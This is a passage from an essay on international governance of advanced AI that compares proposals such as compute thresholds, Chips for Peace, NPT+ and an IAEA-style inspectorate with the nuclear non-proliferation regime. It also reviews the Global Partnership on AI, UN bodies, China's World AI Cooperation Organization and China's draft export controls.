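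Some researchers propose that the international body certify national regulators, which would then inspect companies. This would protect secrets better, because no foreign inspector would need to enter a data centre. But it would also require every government to trust the others to police their own companies, and the reason for having international inspectors is that governments often lack that trust.

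*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes a more drastic proposal, a "Compute Pause Button" modelled partly on the NPT and the IAEA. It calls for a worldwide agreement that could stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of computing. The paper compares this to income tax, where a tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold most of it before paying wages, and auditors later look for evasion. Similarly, the agreement would set the limit, chips and sellers would prevent most violations in advance, and inspectors would then audit the supply chain and the computing logs. A chip might stop working unless its owner renewed a licence, or might connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Sellers would check their customers' identities, and a global registry would record where the chips went.

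Proposals of this kind often use two thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny, 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would reach the training threshold in

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁵ seconds,

or about 28 hours. A smaller cluster could also get there, but would take longer. At a tenth of the speed it would need less than 12 days. Inspectors who watched only the largest clusters could therefore miss a violation.

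The limit would also have to fall over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let a panel of experts lower it whenever a new model matched earlier models on a broad set of tests while using less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, the panel would have to cut a limit of 10²⁵ operations to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years, and the rule would then cover many more data centres. Nuclear inspectors have not had to deal with a falling limit. Most governments could ignore the agreement at first because they had no large data centres, but it might later restrict many of them.

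The usual objection to an IAEA for AI is that powerful countries could ignore it. If the agency relied on the UN Security Council for enforcement, as the IAEA mostly does, the United States and China could each veto any penalty against itself. Despite this serious weakness, the agency could give both countries less reason to race if its inspectors confirmed that neither was secretly training a model above an agreed limit. Both governments would have to let the inspectors in, so the agency would have to begin with an agreement between the two countries.

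### The United Nations and the case for many bodies

Klein and Patrick think the search for a single agency was already fading by early 2024. They expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping organisations with no one in charge. Some would assess the science, and others would set standards, share the benefits or deal with security threats. Membership could vary by task, and governments could begin with voluntary rules while they debated treaties. The drawback is that governments can choose whichever organisation suits them or set up a rival, which Klein and Patrick think is especially likely when the United States and China are at odds.

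In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research for governments but does not tell them what to do. The dialogue lets every member state discuss rules for AI, and its first two meetings were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or forbid anything.

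In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This suggests that the UN bodies can build some shared understanding of the risks, but that Washington would resist any attempt to give them inspection powers.

The nuclear regime also has several parts, including a treaty, a suppliers' group and the Security Council, so having many organisations does not by itself make a regime fail. But one agency does nearly all the international inspection. If two agencies offered to inspect data centres, a government with something to hide would choose the more lenient one. Fragmentation is probably less harmful in standards and research than in inspection.

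### The Global Partnership on AI

Backovsky and Bryson base much of their argument on the Global Partnership on AI, which disappointed them. France and Canada proposed it in 2017, apparently as a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. The partnership opened in June 2020 and had 29 members by 2023, including the United States, the European Union and India.

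The first Trump administration was sceptical and demanded a clause in the founding terms that barred the partnership from developing high-level norms or policy. The clause was originally understood to deny the partnership binding powers like the European Union's. But the steering committee took it to mean that experts should not even study how to govern AI, which astonished UN officials and others who had thought such study was the partnership's main purpose.

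The experts were volunteers who mostly chose their own topics and had little contact with the governments that nominated them. At the 2022 meeting in Tokyo, members spent a lot of time trying to persuade one member to admit another country, and failed. Bryson was one of the first experts, nominated by Germany, so this account is well informed, but it is also a complaint from a participant.

In July 2024 the partnership merged with the AI work of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The new body, with 44 members, kept the partnership's name and still has no power to inspect anyone or set binding rules.

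The partnership's early years give some support to Backovsky and Bryson's claim that an institution needs a leader behind it, because the United States, its most powerful member, deliberately kept it weak. But bad design is another explanation for its early problems. The United States did not make the steering committee choose projects in secret or cut the experts off from their governments. The meetings also improved when Japan took over as chair, which suggests that a well-run organisation could have done more even within the limits the United States set.

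### Chips for Peace and NPT+

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Atoms for Peace, combines American power with a bargain. Hatz lists three commitments: members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold essential inputs such as chips from non-members. Each government would enforce the rules on its own developers, and the threat of losing chips would give countries a reason to join.

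Chips for Peace resembles the nuclear regime after 1974, when members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to use their control of exports to support the NPT. It also shares the suppliers' main political problem, because a few technologically advanced countries would decide who got the chips and the rest might see them as a cartel. The best reply is that any country could join on the same terms. A country excluded by American export controls can do little to qualify, but under Chips for Peace it could gain access by regulating its developers. This would be fairer, provided the offer is also open to China. If it is not, the club would be mainly an alliance against China with some benefits for other members.

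Dodge and Hochberg draw a different lesson from Atoms for Peace. They note that technology and trained people from the programme sometimes ended up in weapons programmes, and argue that schemes for sharing a technology with military uses tend to spread it. The objection is fair, but it is weaker if members can use shared computers without receiving the machines themselves. A supplier cannot easily take back a reactor, whereas a cloud company can close an account the same day. That would also make the members receiving access more dependent, which they might resent.

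Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) propose "NPT+", which would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, set norms for how they use it, and create a system for sharing the benefits. Like the NPT, it starts from the fact that some countries already have the technology. Hatz presents it as partly a response to the difficulty of verification, since this kind of agreement may need less intrusive monitoring than one based on measuring everything a country's AI can do.

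In Verdier's model of the NPT, norms of use could reduce the rewards and penalties needed to persuade a country to join. Suppose again that having the technology is worth 100 to a country and costs 20, so the rewards and penalties must total at least 80. Suppose also that 45 of the 100 comes from protection against other countries' AI. If the leading countries promised not to use AI to threaten others, and everyone believed them, the country's own AI would be worth only 55, and the rewards and penalties would have to total only 35.

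The claim that "everyone believed them" is the weak point. The nuclear-weapon states promised to pursue disarmament but did little about it for two decades, and no inspector checked whether they kept the promise. A norm against using AI for spying or military threats would be even harder to check. Sharing benefits is therefore likely to be the stronger part of the offer, because members would notice at once if it stopped.

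Like the NPT, NPT+ would divide countries into two classes. Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the more radical idea behind the Baruch Plan, international control of the technology. They accept that governments would have to give up much of their sovereignty and that there is no modern precedent. International control would treat countries more equally than NPT+, but the countries that are ahead would have to concede the most.

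### Leading without monopolising

Backovsky and Bryson advise Washington to use its commercial lead in AI to start a legitimate regime while it still can. Because American regulation is weak, they think it would be wise for Washington to work with governments that have moved faster, certainly the European Union and possibly China. They want one central agency to do both political and technical work, as the IAEA does, and to have expert staff and enough independence to be an honest broker. They recommend that governments set it up before agreeing on a treaty, so that it has time to gain experience.

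They put less weight on the differences between AI and nuclear technology than most critics do. Computing needs chips, energy and buildings, which someone has to own and guard. The IAEA already audits private companies in a difficult technical field, and its work covers medicine and farming as well as reactors, so they see no reason an agency could not handle a technology with many uses. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI agency is impossible, but it leaves open what its inspectors would measure.

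The harder problem for Chips for Peace, NPT+ and Backovsky and Bryson's plan is that they all need a leading country willing to accept some of the rules it asks others to follow. In July 2026 Dodge and Hochberg wrote that the United States had publicly committed to winning an economic and technological race and had removed the previous administration's regulations to move faster. A government with that policy is unlikely to volunteer for inspections.

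Backovsky and Bryson's best reply comes from climate policy. In 1985 the Reagan administration rejected an international body to assess climate research. Three years later it supported the creation of the IPCC, after American and international officials had persuaded it that such a body would be useful. The officials built the panel on two existing UN agencies, an arrangement Backovsky and Bryson consider mostly dysfunctional. The example shows that a reluctant government can change its mind quickly. But the IPCC only assesses research, which requires little of governments, so the example is more encouraging for the UN's scientific panel on AI than for an inspectorate.

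West Germany and Japan complained that NPT inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, because the nuclear-weapon states would not have to accept them. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA too. The offer excluded anything to do with national security, including weapons, but it weakened the complaint. Washington could follow this precedent by opening some commercial data centres to inspectors while keeping military ones closed. That would be easier to accept than full equality in inspections, and it would give inspectors practice.

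### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded an international AI institution without waiting for the United States. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and 12 Asian countries. Brazil and Serbia had also been members of the Global Partnership on AI, so some governments evidently do not feel they have to choose between the two organizations.

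Five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed the agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature approved it on 6 November, the first of 38 founding members to do so (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The organisation is not yet fully operating.

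Its appeal rests on inclusion. At the launch, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If all of them went to the other 37 founding members, each would get a useful but modest 27 or so a year.

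Xinhua reported three days after the signing that the organisation's first priority is to help members build their AI abilities. The organisation will also match countries that need technology with those that have it, encourage open-source AI, and support the United Nations' role in governing AI. None of these activities involves inspections or prohibitions, and joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a member's own AI development.

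Members that come to trust the organisation through the training it provides might later accept it as an inspector, as happened with the early IAEA. But the IAEA's statute provided for inspections from the beginning, both superpowers were founding members, and its headquarters are in neutral Austria. The new organisation has its headquarters in the country that proposed it, and the United States has not joined.

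Dodge and Hochberg, writing three days before the signing, called the plan a way for Beijing to pose as the architect of AI governance, spread technology to its friends and slow the United States down with rules. The fear about rules seems misplaced, since the organisation has promised to constrain its members very little and the United States is not a member. The concern about spreading technology is better founded, because the organisation lists that among its aims. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the members share. A model for diagnosing crop disease would raise no concern, but an open-weight model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen would undermine every non-proliferation scheme described so far.

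### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, three months after the signing, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, 23 of them related to AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure, and some designs for advanced AI chips (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)).

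Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The public could comment until 15 November, with a final version to follow. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) said the registration requirement would apply immediately, even to exports already under way. An analyst quoted in the same article expects the United States to retaliate with its own restrictions.

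The draft shows that Beijing no longer regards every export of Chinese AI as a gain. But the banned items are mostly state secrets and industrial advantages, and Chinese analysts told Global Times that companies could still export the restricted technologies if they followed the rules. If Beijing also required a licence to publish a powerful model's weights, it could stop a dangerous release, which export rules on chips cannot do.

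The United States and China are therefore both building national control systems, mainly to protect themselves from each other. They could later coordinate these systems, much as the nuclear suppliers did with the export licences each government already issued. For example, Washington could refuse chips to unvetted buyers while Beijing refused licences for models that gave serious help with biological weapons. The AI dialogue the two governments agreed on in September would be a natural place to discuss such coordination.

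### Leadership from elsewhere

If Washington does not lead, China is the obvious alternative for sharing AI. It has capable open-weight models, money for training, and now an organisation with 38 founding members. It is much less able to impose limits, because it has far less computing power than the United States and cannot cut off the chips American companies use. A Chinese-led rule would therefore restrain American developers only if Washington agreed.

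The European Union has more experience with binding rules. Its AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so it can influence American and Chinese developers without their governments' consent. But a company can keep its newest model out of Europe and go on training it elsewhere. The EU's market gives it influence over products sold there, but much less over a secret military project or a model a foreign company uses only internally.

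The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea together make most of the machines, chips and memory that advanced AI needs, so in theory they could set conditions for both American and Chinese buyers. But all four depend on the United States for their defence, as West Germany did when it renounced nuclear weapons, and they are unlikely to use this power against Washington.

Smaller countries can still take the initiative. Ireland called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1950s, years before the superpowers wanted one, and Canada led the public campaign to make the NPT permanent. A group of such countries could pay for research on inspection methods, open their own data centres to trial inspections and train inspectors. They could not make the United States or China accept the results, but if those two governments ever agreed on a limit, the two would not have to wait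 a decade for someone able to check it.
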